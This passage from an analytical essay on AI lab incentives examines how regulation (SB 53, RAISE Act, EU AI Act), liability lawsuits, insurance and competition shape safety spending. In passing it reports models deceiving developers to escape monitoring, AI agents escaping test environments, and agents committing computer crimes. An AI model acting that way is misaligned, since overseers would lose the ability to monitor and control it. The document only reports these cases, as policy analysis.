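| Risk reports | Publish one with each new model, and send the state a summary of risks from internal use about every three months | Broadly as in SB 53 | Send the Commission a report on each model's risks and safeguards | Dangerous-capability tests, outside evaluations, system cards |
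| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Monitoring and incident response |
| Security | Describe how the company protects unreleased model weights | Broadly as in SB 53 | Protect weights against specified kinds of attacker | Security teams |

SB 53 sets few standards for the quality of this work. A large developer has to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. It may choose its own thresholds and tests, but it must follow the document it writes and may not mislead the public about doing so. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026)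 that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

A company can meet these standards with competent testers, lawyers and security staff, without studying how to control AI systems far more capable than today's. SB 53 does address some alignment risks. A company's framework has to cover the risk that a model used internally might circumvent oversight. The law also treats it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. These provisions give a lab a reason to test and monitor its current models, but they don't require long-term research. A lab that closed its program on controlling future models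 could probably still carry out every duty in the table.

The incident rule could discourage a lab from looking closely for incidents. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a lab with good monitoring will have more to report than one that rarely checks. The company must explain in its framework how it identifies incidents, which limits this problem, but it decides how ambitious those methods are.

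Current rules therefore give labs a reason to keep the staff who test, document and secure models, but little reason to fund the forward-looking research that March's theory suggests is already the most vulnerable to cuts. A lab might still fund that research in case a much stricter law passes. The Senate draft might allow the government to block any model whose developer failed to show that it was safe. Under such a law, better methods of control could determine whether a lab was able to sell its product at all.

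### How Anthropic met SB 53

Anthropic showed how a lab can turn voluntary work into legal compliance. On December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control over them, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also explains how Anthropic rates a model's capabilities in these areas, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

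Anthropic describes much of its SB 53 compliance framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. It had published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and was already releasing system cards with its models. In option terms, the staff and tests behind that policy were the early investment, SB 53 made them more valuable, and Anthropic exercised the option by producing the compliance framework. This was a small step, since Anthropic mostly adapted existing procedures and did not mention expanding its testing.

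Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic says the policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it. Keeping the documents separate also lets Anthropic revise the policy's promises more freely, as it did in February 2026. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and justify material changes, so an ambitious promise there would become legally enforceable. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, which limits what Anthropic can say in the voluntary policy.

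This episode fits the hedge hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. The Responsible Scaling Policy came a month before Biden's executive order and two years before SB 53. Anthropic may have expected rules of some kind, but it could not have known what they would contain. Anthropic was also well prepared for these rules partly because lawmakers had drawn on what it and its competitors were already doing. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the frameworks of Anthropic and other companies served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice.

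Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, arguing that a legal requirement would stop labs from quietly abandoning their commitments "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies." A lab that already bears the cost of publishing its tests has a commercial reason to want its rivals to bear it too. A company that wants to protect its investment in safety work would therefore be expected to endorse the bill, but so would one that believes the rules would make AI safer.

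### Labs that started with less

An unprepared lab can quickly catch up on the written part of these duties. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. Williams and Freund count 12 companies, including Anthropic, that had published frameworks by early 2026, and say that many modeled theirs on Anthropic's. A late starter can also use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public-domain template that draws mainly on the EU code and supplies sample wording with blanks to fill in.

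Experienced testers are harder to copy, but the rules do not say how many a company needs. Olson counts about 200 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Both companies could comply with SB 53 if they described their procedures honestly and followed them, although OpenAI's tests would probably reveal much more. The law rewards a large team only if regulators, customers or courts can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one.

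California's legislators found that some developers' reports were too inconsistent or inadequate to protect the public. SB 53 therefore probably changed more for those companies than for the ones whose practices it copied. The size of the difference is unknown, because labs do not appear to have published their compliance costs.

### What an unprepared lab stands to lose

The fines in the state laws are too small to justify the cost of a serious testing program. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's amendments cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, which has revenue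 just above $500 million. The testing team in the earlier example cost $200 million a year, so it would have to prevent 200 of California's maximum fines annually to pay for itself. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that private citizens cannot sue under New York's act, which leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

The EU's fines are much larger. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. If preparing for the rules lowered the yearly chance of that fine by 20 percentage points, it would save an expected $240 million a year, enough to pay for the team. A ten-point reduction would save $120 million, which would not be enough. The Commission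 is also unlikely to impose the maximum for a first or minor breach, so even these fines justify a large team only if the lab expects firm enforcement.

A delay could cost a developer more than a fine, but SB 53 creates little delay because developers do not need the state's approval and can publish their risk report on the day they release the model. How much early preparation saves also depends on the notice period, which has varied. SB 53 took effect three months after it became law. New York gave developers nine months from the final text, and the EU allowed two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. A company can write a framework in three months. It would struggle to recruit and train a good testing team in that time, but SB 53 does not require one.

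Losing a market is the most expensive outcome. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, and the American export controls removed two of Anthropic's models from every market. Suppose a model earns $50 million a day, and a lab with experienced safeguard engineers can satisfy the government in 19 days while a lab without them needs 60. Having those engineers then saves about $2 billion, the same as the saving in the original formula. The amounts are invented, but Anthropic probably recovered faster because it already had people who could build and test a new filter.

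The same case shows why this kind of saving is hard to rely on. Commerce acted against a lab that had tested its safeguards extensively, over a technique that also worked on other companies' models. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration as shaping the industry through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. If officials choose their targets unpredictably, a safety team does less to prevent a shutdown, though it can still shorten one. This favors investing in engineers who can fix a safeguard in days and staff whom government testers already know and trust, since a well-written framework would have helped Anthropic much less.

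Lawsuits could add to these costs. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

Considering only the written rules, preparing early seems to save labs little in the United States and potentially a lot in Europe. The hedge hypothesis is therefore less plausible if labs were preparing for the state laws that passed than if they were preparing for European enforcement, sudden government intervention or a future law much stricter than SB 53.

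### When regulators wait

Rinehart argues that lawmakers can wait, partly because governments already have tools to regulate AI. In early 2025, Rinehart counted more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law, the power to recall products and a series of court cases. The industry is therefore regulated even if a legislature passes no AI statute.

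If governments follow this advice, a new statute is unlikely in an ordinary year but could become much more likely after an accident. Suppose a law has a 3% chance of passing in a calm year and a 60% chance in a year with a serious AI incident, and that one year in five has such an incident. The average yearly chance is 14.4%, well above the 10% break-even point for the team in the earlier example. Yet in four years out of five, regulation would seem remote to anyone watching the legislature. Laws that follow an accident may also take effect quickly, which makes early preparation more valuable.

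A global company also has to consider many governments, each of which can wait before regulating. If five of them each had an independent 5% chance of adopting a demanding rule in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. Rinehart argued against rushed state laws in February 2025, and three states have enacted frontier AI laws since then.

Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but thinks they should use the time to prepare. Bullock and Christoph Winter call this approach "radical optionality." Governments would require companies to report on risks, protect whistleblowers, improve how agencies share information and hire people who understand the technology. They could then regulate competently if AI became far more powerful. Bullock points to Britain's AI Security Institute,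 which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, as an early success. A regulator that builds this capacity buys a real option of its own. The carrying cost is the yearly expense of paying expert staff who may never have to enforce a strict rule.

Bullock acknowledges that people who are confident that strict rules would do more good than harm will think the plan does too little, and that libertarians may worry that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock replies that companies could benefit too, because they might prefer a government that can respond in a targeted way if the public suddenly demands regulation. The export controls of June 2026 are an example of a less targeted response, because the government used a broad power on short notice, with no published standard for what a lab had to do.

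Bullock's plan would make light reporting rules likely soon and strict rules less likely in the near term. It would also shorten the time between a decision to regulate and an enforceable rule, because the agency would already have the experts to write and apply it. Labs would then have less time to catch up. Expert regulators would also be better at spotting a superficial evaluation, so a lab would gain more from a strong testing team. Some of Bullock's colleagues at LawAI now want governments to move faster. After several AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold, its director of US law and policy, said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting with the power to investigate.

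## Safety work as protection against lawsuits

A lab can lose money over an unsafe product even if no legislature passes an AI law. People the product injures can sue under tort law, which decides when one party must compensate another for harm, and state attorneys general can sue under consumer protection statutes. Over two days in October 2026, eight attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

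A statute usually takes effect on a known date, and a lab can build much of what it needs to comply after the legislature votes. In a lawsuit, the court examines what the lab did before the injury. The foothold strategy of keeping a small testing team and expanding it when necessary therefore suits an unsettled bill but works poorly against lawsuits. Expanding the team once a suit arrives may prevent the next injury, but it cannot improve the lab's record in the case it already faces.

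The threat of lawsuits remains when a bill fails, because existing law already applies. It is harder to plan for than regulation, since courts decide one dispute at a time and no text lists what a lab has to do. Safety work still partly resembles an option, because courts have not settled how tort law applies to chatbots. If a ruling greatly expanded developers' liability, a lab with good safeguards would benefit from having started early.

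### Negligence and the Hand formula

Many of the suits allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care and that its failure to meet that duty caused the injury. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of that harm.

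Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm, and a filter costing $3 million a year would cut that chance to 2%. The filter would prevent an expected $6 million of harm a year (3% of $200 million), so a lab that leaves it out is negligent. If the filter cost $8 million a year, the lab could reasonably do without it.

A careful lab does not have to pay for accidents that happen anyway, at least if the court judges its precautions correctly. Under strict liability, which applies to some defective products, a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. The lab's expected yearly costs in the example, including the filter, would be:

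| What the lab does | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the filter | $10 million | $10 million |
| Installs the filter | $3 million | $7 million |

A lab gains more from installing the filter under negligence law than under strict liability, but once it has taken every precaution the formula requires, negligence law doesn't reward it for doing more. Under strict liability, a lab still benefits from any measure that makes accidents rarer. Compared with negligence, strict liability makes preventing accidents more valuable to a lab and proof of careful work less valuable.

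Courts seldom do this arithmetic, and for rare AI accidents nobody knows the probabilities. They often look at what other companies do, but matching them is not always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tugboat owners at fault for lacking working radios, which would have warned their crews of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. One lab's research can therefore increase its rivals' legal exposure, because a rival that lacks a cheap safeguard looks careless once the lab has shown that it works.

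### How safety work changes expected damages

Safety work lowers expected damages most directly by preventing accidents. It also leaves records, such as test reports and release reviews, that help a lab show it took reasonable care. Complying with a statute can also help, but American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of care rather than a complete defense, because a statute may set only a minimum standard. A lab that follows its SB 53 framework could therefore still lose a negligence suit.

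The same records can hurt the lab. If a test revealed a danger, or an employee warned about it in writing, plaintiffs can argue that the lab knew and released the product anyway. Consciously disregarding a danger can also justify punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant.

Suppose an untested model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost the lab $1 billion in damages, so expected damages are $20 million. Testing finds a flaw, and repairing it cuts the chance to 1%. Even if the test reports helped plaintiffs win 50% more in damages, expected damages would fall to $15 million. If the lab found the flaw and did not repair it, the chance would stay at 2% and expected damages would rise to $30 million.

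Liability therefore encourages a lab to test for problems it is willing to fix, but may discourage it from looking for others. It can also make managers wary of written warnings, or lead them to send sensitive findings through lawyers in the hope of keeping them confidential. That would weaken the internal dissent that March's simulation suggests an organization needs.

American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make one. Warnings from before the accident have no comparable protection. A lab that wanted only to limit its legal exposure might therefore prefer to fix problems after a suit, unless the first accident was likely to be very expensive.

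### The suits against chatbot makers

The first prominent case concerned Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to invented personalities. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined to rule, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Because there was no trial, the case left open how much care a chatbot maker owes its users.

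The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the company had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week, and that its monitoring system had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content without anyone intervening. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The parents used the company's safety systems as evidence of what it knew, while OpenAI used them as evidence of the care it had taken.

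Many more suits followed. In June 2026, a parent whose child had died by suicide sued OpenAI (Washenko, 2026, *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*). In October, the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Bernard and Hendrix note that California has consolidated many of Tech Justice Law's earlier suits against OpenAI in one coordinated proceeding, so a single ruling there could affect many claims.

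Both companies added protections after the first suits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations. The companies also faced government pressure, since the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September and California had enacted a law on them in October. The timing looks more like a reaction to legal trouble than preparation for it. The measures protect users of current products, and neither company needed research on controlling more capable models to introduce them.

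### When safety promises become evidence

According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege that the company kept up a façade of safety through, among other things, its largely abandoned nonprofit status and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They cite whistleblowers' warnings as evidence that OpenAI should have known of the dangers.

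The states also raise the danger of AI agents committing computer crimes, citing OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Liability could therefore encourage labs to work on controlling AI systems as well as protecting vulnerable users. But the states used OpenAI's admissions against it, which gives other labs a reason to disclose less.

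These are allegations, and OpenAI may defeat them. Still, they show how publishing a safety commitment can expose a lab to more legal risk than making none. A lab that promises computing power for safety research may immediately gain the trust of employees and customers, but if it later diverts that power to a product, it gives plaintiffs evidence for a deception claim. The cost of a safety program should therefore include the legal risk of failing to deliver it.

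A recent settlement gives some idea of the sums involved. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to resolve claims by a coalition of 51 attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The case concerned Facebook and Instagram, not AI models. The states alleged that Meta designed features that drove compulsive use by young people, illegally collected data on children under 13, and misled the public about the risks. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that in June a federal judge had refused to decide the states' claims without a trial because the parties disputed the facts, including what Meta knew about its underage users.

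The judge approved Meta's settlement on August 26, 2026, eight days after the trial began, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). A separate deal with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta did not admit wrongdoing, but it accepted an independent auditor, time limits for teenagers and a ban on further deceptive statements about its safety features. Individuals and schools can still bring their own claims.

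Seventeen billion dollars is 17,000 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. Suppose a lab saw a 25% chance of a settlement this large over the next decade and thought better safeguards would halve that chance. Ignoring discounting, it would expect to save about $2.1 billion, or $210 million a year, roughly the cost of the testing team in the earlier example. This estimate is probably too high for most labs, since few have nearly as many teenage users as Meta. It still suggests that deception suits give labs a much stronger financial reason to prepare than the state AI laws do.

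### Bills that would protect developers

Some lawmakers have proposed giving developers more certain legal protection for safety work. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The original version would have given developers of certified models a defense against suits for personal injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

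The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) offered developers protection from liability without requiring certification. A developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a transparency report with the model. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

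The protection would not have helped OpenAI against suits over individual deaths, because it covered disasters that have not happened yet. Large labs could easily meet its terms. The protocol had to summarize the developer's tests, danger thresholds and security, all of which the developer would choose. A developer with such a protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's rules, or by giving a federal agency access to evaluate its models.

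Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and extra testing at $30 million a year would halve that chance. Under ordinary liability, the testing is worth buying because it saves an expected $50 million a year. Under SB 3444, a lab that had already published and followed a modest protocol would owe nothing with or without the extra testing, so the testing would have no legal value. It might even create legal risk, because a lab that tested thoroughly and ignored the results could look reckless.

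OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. OpenAI told Wired that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law typically disregards a company's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, and that intent involving AI would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said the bill offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

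OpenAI's support is what we would expect if labs invest in safety as a hedge. It already published a safety framework and reports on its models, and the bill would have turned those documents into protection against very large claims. Anthropic published similar documents and would have gained the same protection, so its opposition counts against the idea that labs treat safety work purely as a hedge. However, Anthropic gave up little by opposing the bill, which was unlikely to pass according to experts who spoke to Munis, and its opposition supported its reputation for caution. Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

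The Illinois Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline three times and sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 without a recorded committee vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Another bill, HB 5044, would have moved in the opposite direction. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported HB 5044, the bill would have treated chatbots as products, and their providers could have been strictly liable for the harm they cause.

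In July, Illinois did enact SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, as Edinger reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). An audit can help a lab prove that it was careful, but an unfavorable one could become a plaintiff's best evidence.

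### Whether a good reputation softens the blow

A lawsuit can also lower a company's share price, and a reputation for responsibility might limit the fall. *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) tested this idea with an event study of 178 negative legal or regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. An event study compares a share's movement around a piece of news with the movement expected from the wider market's performance.

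Companies whose social activities benefited society lost less value after such news. Activities aimed at customers, suppliers and other trading partners brought no similar benefit. The paper's explanation is that activities with no obvious commercial return suggest good intentions, so investors and others are more willing to treat the offense as a mistake.

If this pattern holds for AI labs, published research that helps the whole field would cushion a lab's share price better than a filter that protects its own customers. Labs would then have a financial reason to fund some of the work that current rules neglect. But the study did not cover AI labs, and the companies' legal trouble could concern something quite different from their good works. When a lab is sued over safety, its safety record may hurt it, because plaintiffs can call the record a pretense, as the attorneys general have done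 with OpenAI.

### Insurers as private regulators

A lab can also buy liability insurance, which gives the insurer its own reason to care about the lab's precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) examines whether this could make frontier AI safer. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

Insurance initially creates what economists call moral hazard, which weakens the incentive to be careful because someone else pays for accidents. Insurers can counteract it by making customers bear part of each loss, monitoring their conduct, and charging riskier customers more or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes spread good safety practices and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced risks to win customers,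 and encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

Insurance could help most where liability alone provides too little incentive, as with a "judgment-proof" company, which has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. A large lab could afford most individual injury claims, but perhaps not a catastrophe. Suppose a lab with $100 billion in assets has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. Halving that chance would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm a year, so under the Hand formula, the lab would be negligent if it skipped a $300 million precaution that did so. But the lab can lose at most its $100 billion, so the precaution would save it an expected $50 million a year, making it a poor investment for shareholders.

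Trout finds other distortions in the frontier AI industry. Safety research has large upfront costs and much of its benefit goes to competitors, so each lab has a reason to do too little of it. Labs are also racing for market share, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Insurers can contribute less when risks are small or accidents involve a product's own buyers, because market pressure already supplements liability in those cases.

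Trout therefore proposes a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks. Ideally, a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, would cover a few major developers. The rules would bar pure captives, which are insurers that companies set up to cover only themselves. Trout does not expect the mutual to form unless policymakers intervene.

If an insurer lowered a lab's premium when the lab improved its safeguards, safety work would save the lab money every year, before any accident or lawsuit. That would make the work easier to justify over activities with quicker returns, provided the insurer could tell good safeguards from weak ones. A mutual insurer might also pay for research on controlling more capable models, since its member labs would share the cost and the benefit.

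## How competition changes the value and cost of safety work

A rival's progress can change what a lab spends on safety even if laws, lawsuits and insurance premiums stay the same. Under the earlier formula, a lab should keep a testing team as long as L × S exceeds c, where L is the yearly chance of a rule, S is what the lab would save by being ready when the rule arrives, and c is the yearly carrying cost. Competition can affect all three variables.

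### Three channels

Competition most obviously raises the carrying cost, c. Suppose the team in the earlier example costs $200 million a year. Its staff cost $100 million, its experiments use computing power that could have earned $60 million, and its checks delay releases, which loses $40 million in sales. If a rival catches up, customers leave during even a short delay, and the lab needs every chip to serve those who remain. If the same experiments now cost the lab $150 million and the same delays cost $250 million, c rises to $500 million, although the team has not hired anyone.

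At a 20% yearly chance of a rule, L × S is $400 million, so the lab now loses $100 million a year by keeping the team. The break-even chance has risen from 10% to 25%, so the lab disbands the team even though regulation is as likely as before. An outsider who follows only headcount and legislation would see this as a loss of interest in safety. If the lab expects the shortage of computing power to be temporary, it should still keep the team for up to three years, because rebuilding it would cost $300 million.

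Competition also raises the value of being ready for a new rule. A lab without close rivals loses sales while it catches up, but its customers wait for it. If a prepared rival sells a similar model, some of those customers leave for good. If the rival is unprepared, a lab that is ready can win the rival's customers. In both cases S rises. If it rose from $2 billion to $3 billion, the team would be worth keeping even at the higher carrying cost.

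Preparing early may not give a lab an advantage if almost no other lab is ready. A government may hesitate to enforce a rule that would take every leading model off the market, and may postpone it instead. But the lab that prepared may also show the government that compliance is possible, which would leave its rivals without that excuse for delay.

Competition could make regulation more or less likely. Labs in a hurry may cause more accidents, and laws often follow accidents. But a government that sees AI as a contest between countries may be reluctant to slow its own companies. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stresses national leadership in AI. It also notes that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race.

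The table shows how the channels can offset or reinforce one another. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | L | S | c | Yearly gain from keeping the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | $2 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| Rivalry raises the carrying cost | 20% | $2 billion | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Unprepared labs also lose customers for good | 20% | $3 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
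| Cost rises, and accidents make a rule more likely | 30% | $2 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| Cost rises, and governments become reluctant to regulate | 10% | $2 billion | $500 million | −$300 million |

The lab bears the higher carrying cost immediately but benefits from a higher S only if a rule arrives. By March's argument about quick and slow returns, managers are therefore likely to notice the cost more readily than the benefit, even when the benefit is larger.

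### How rivals erode the value of waiting

A lab that postpones a release has more time to test the model. Whether the delay is worth it depends partly on what its competitors will do in the meantime.

A firm without competitors can wait to invest until it expects to do much better than break even. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, showed that competition removes most of the value of the option to wait, because a firm that holds back leaves room for others to expand. Firms then invest when they expect to do little better than break even. This result assumes that firms commit to their plans in advance. If they can react to one another, a range of outcomes is possible in theory, including some in which waiting keeps part of its value.

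Grenadier's result implies that AI labs would release models earlier and have less time for tests that must finish before launch. Competition could also speed up some safety investment. The option to wait gives a lab a reason to put off an expensive compliance system until a bill passes. If the first lab to comply would win hospitals or government agencies as customers, its rivals would have less reason to wait.

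Competing firms do not always rush to invest. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) modeled two firms that can each start a research project to win the same patent. To start, a firm must pay a fixed sum that it cannot recover. The discovery then comes at a random time, and the value of the patent rises and falls unpredictably.

The formula for a firm without rivals shows how valuable waiting can be. If the discount rate is 5% and the patent's value isn't expected to grow, the firm should wait until the project is worth about 1.9 times its cost when the patent's value has a volatility of 20% a year, and about 3.3 times its cost when the volatility is 40%.

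When two firms compete for a patent, one may start early because it fears that the other will, which is called preemption. But starting also gives the rival a reason to hurry, since it may lose the patent while it waits. Each firm can foresee this reaction and hold back to avoid setting off a race, so both may wait even longer than a single firm would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end and the sprint begins.

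Such mutual delay is more likely when the value of the patent is very uncertain, when discoveries come slowly once research begins, and when the discount rate is high. AI labs face that kind of uncertainty, but their discoveries probably don't come slowly, since they release improved models every few months and can see how customers respond. They are also already racing, so waiting can no longer keep a race from starting. Delay seems more plausible for a specific dangerous ability that no lab has yet offered, if each lab expects the others to match it within weeks. A lab would then gain little by releasing it first and could take time to test it without losing much.

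### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

Tan argues that the danger of a catastrophe has no effect on the choice between deploying first and letting a rival do so, if both would suffer equally. The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks, and its two players are mainly countries such as the United States and China.

Let P be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, q the chance that it is safe, and D the loss to each player if it is not. Let f be the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The expected payoffs are:

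First to deploy: (1 − f) × q × P − (1 − q) × D − I

Second: f × q × P − (1 − q) × D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q) × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever P exceeds I / [q × (1 − 2f)], however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the player who comes second gets nothing. Going first is then better once the prize exceeds $125 billion. If a catastrophe would cost each player $500 billion, the 20% risk gives each an expected loss of $100 billion. With a prize of $200 billion, the first to deploy has an expected prize of $160 billion, which after the deployment cost and the expected loss from catastrophe leaves a net loss of $40 billion. A player who lets the rival go first expects to lose $100 billion, so both rush to deploy even though each expects a loss.

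Tan calls the range of prizes in which this happens the "suicide region." It grows as the catastrophe gets worse:

| Loss to each player | Going first beats coming second above | The first player expects a profit above | The two players together gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $125 billion | $125 billion | $125 billion |
| $500 billion | $125 billion | $250 billion | $375 billion |
| $1 trillion | $125 billion | $375 billion | $625 billion |

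In the model, safety comes from time spent on research before deployment, with diminishing returns. If two years of research gave an 80% chance of safety, another two years would raise it to 96% and cut each player's expected loss from $100 billion to about $20 billion. Neither player can count on getting the second two years, because the other may deploy first.

A penalty can deter a player from deploying because only the player who deploys pays it. Tan considers a private liability that the first player owes if its AGI proves unsafe. When the second player gets nothing, the liability must be at least 2D, twice the loss each player suffers, to prevent deployment that would leave the two worse off together. Otherwise the first player would ignore both its rival's loss and its own, which it expects to suffer anyway. In the example, a liability of $1 trillion raises the threshold from $125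 billion to $375 billion.

Tan acknowledges that no company could pay a penalty that large, but a smaller one would still help. A liability of $250 billion would raise the threshold to $187.5 billion. Tan suggests making the developer deposit money in advance and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Under the formula, the developer would pay only if the AGI is unsafe. If an uncertified developer were sure to lose its deposit, $200 billion would be enough in the example, since that is the same expected loss as a 20% chance of losing $1 trillion.

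Sharing the prize also works. If the player who came second received a third of the value, the threshold would again be $375 billion. Tan prefers to combine liability with a "windfall clause," an agreement to distribute part of the gains, because a penalty alone may not deter a player who expects to lose everything by coming second.

Good safety work can even encourage a player to race. If a player thinks its AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects to lose $50 billion more if the rival deploys first. It would then want to go first for any prize above $62.5 billion, half the original threshold. Tan sees this logic in Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that the company needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

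Tan models when players deploy AGI, not how much they spend on safety, and takes as given how fast they learn to make it safe. The model therefore cannot show that a lab would close a safety team. It does suggest that a penalty on one firm can restrain that firm even when a danger to everyone cannot. This matters for the hedge hypothesis because a lab that prepares for fines, lawsuits or the loss of a market is responding to costs that its rivals would not share. The penalty still has to be large compared with the prize. The EU fine of $1.2 billion in the earlier example would barely affect a threshold of $125 billion, while an order to withdraw the product would take away the prize.

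### Whether second place is worth nothing

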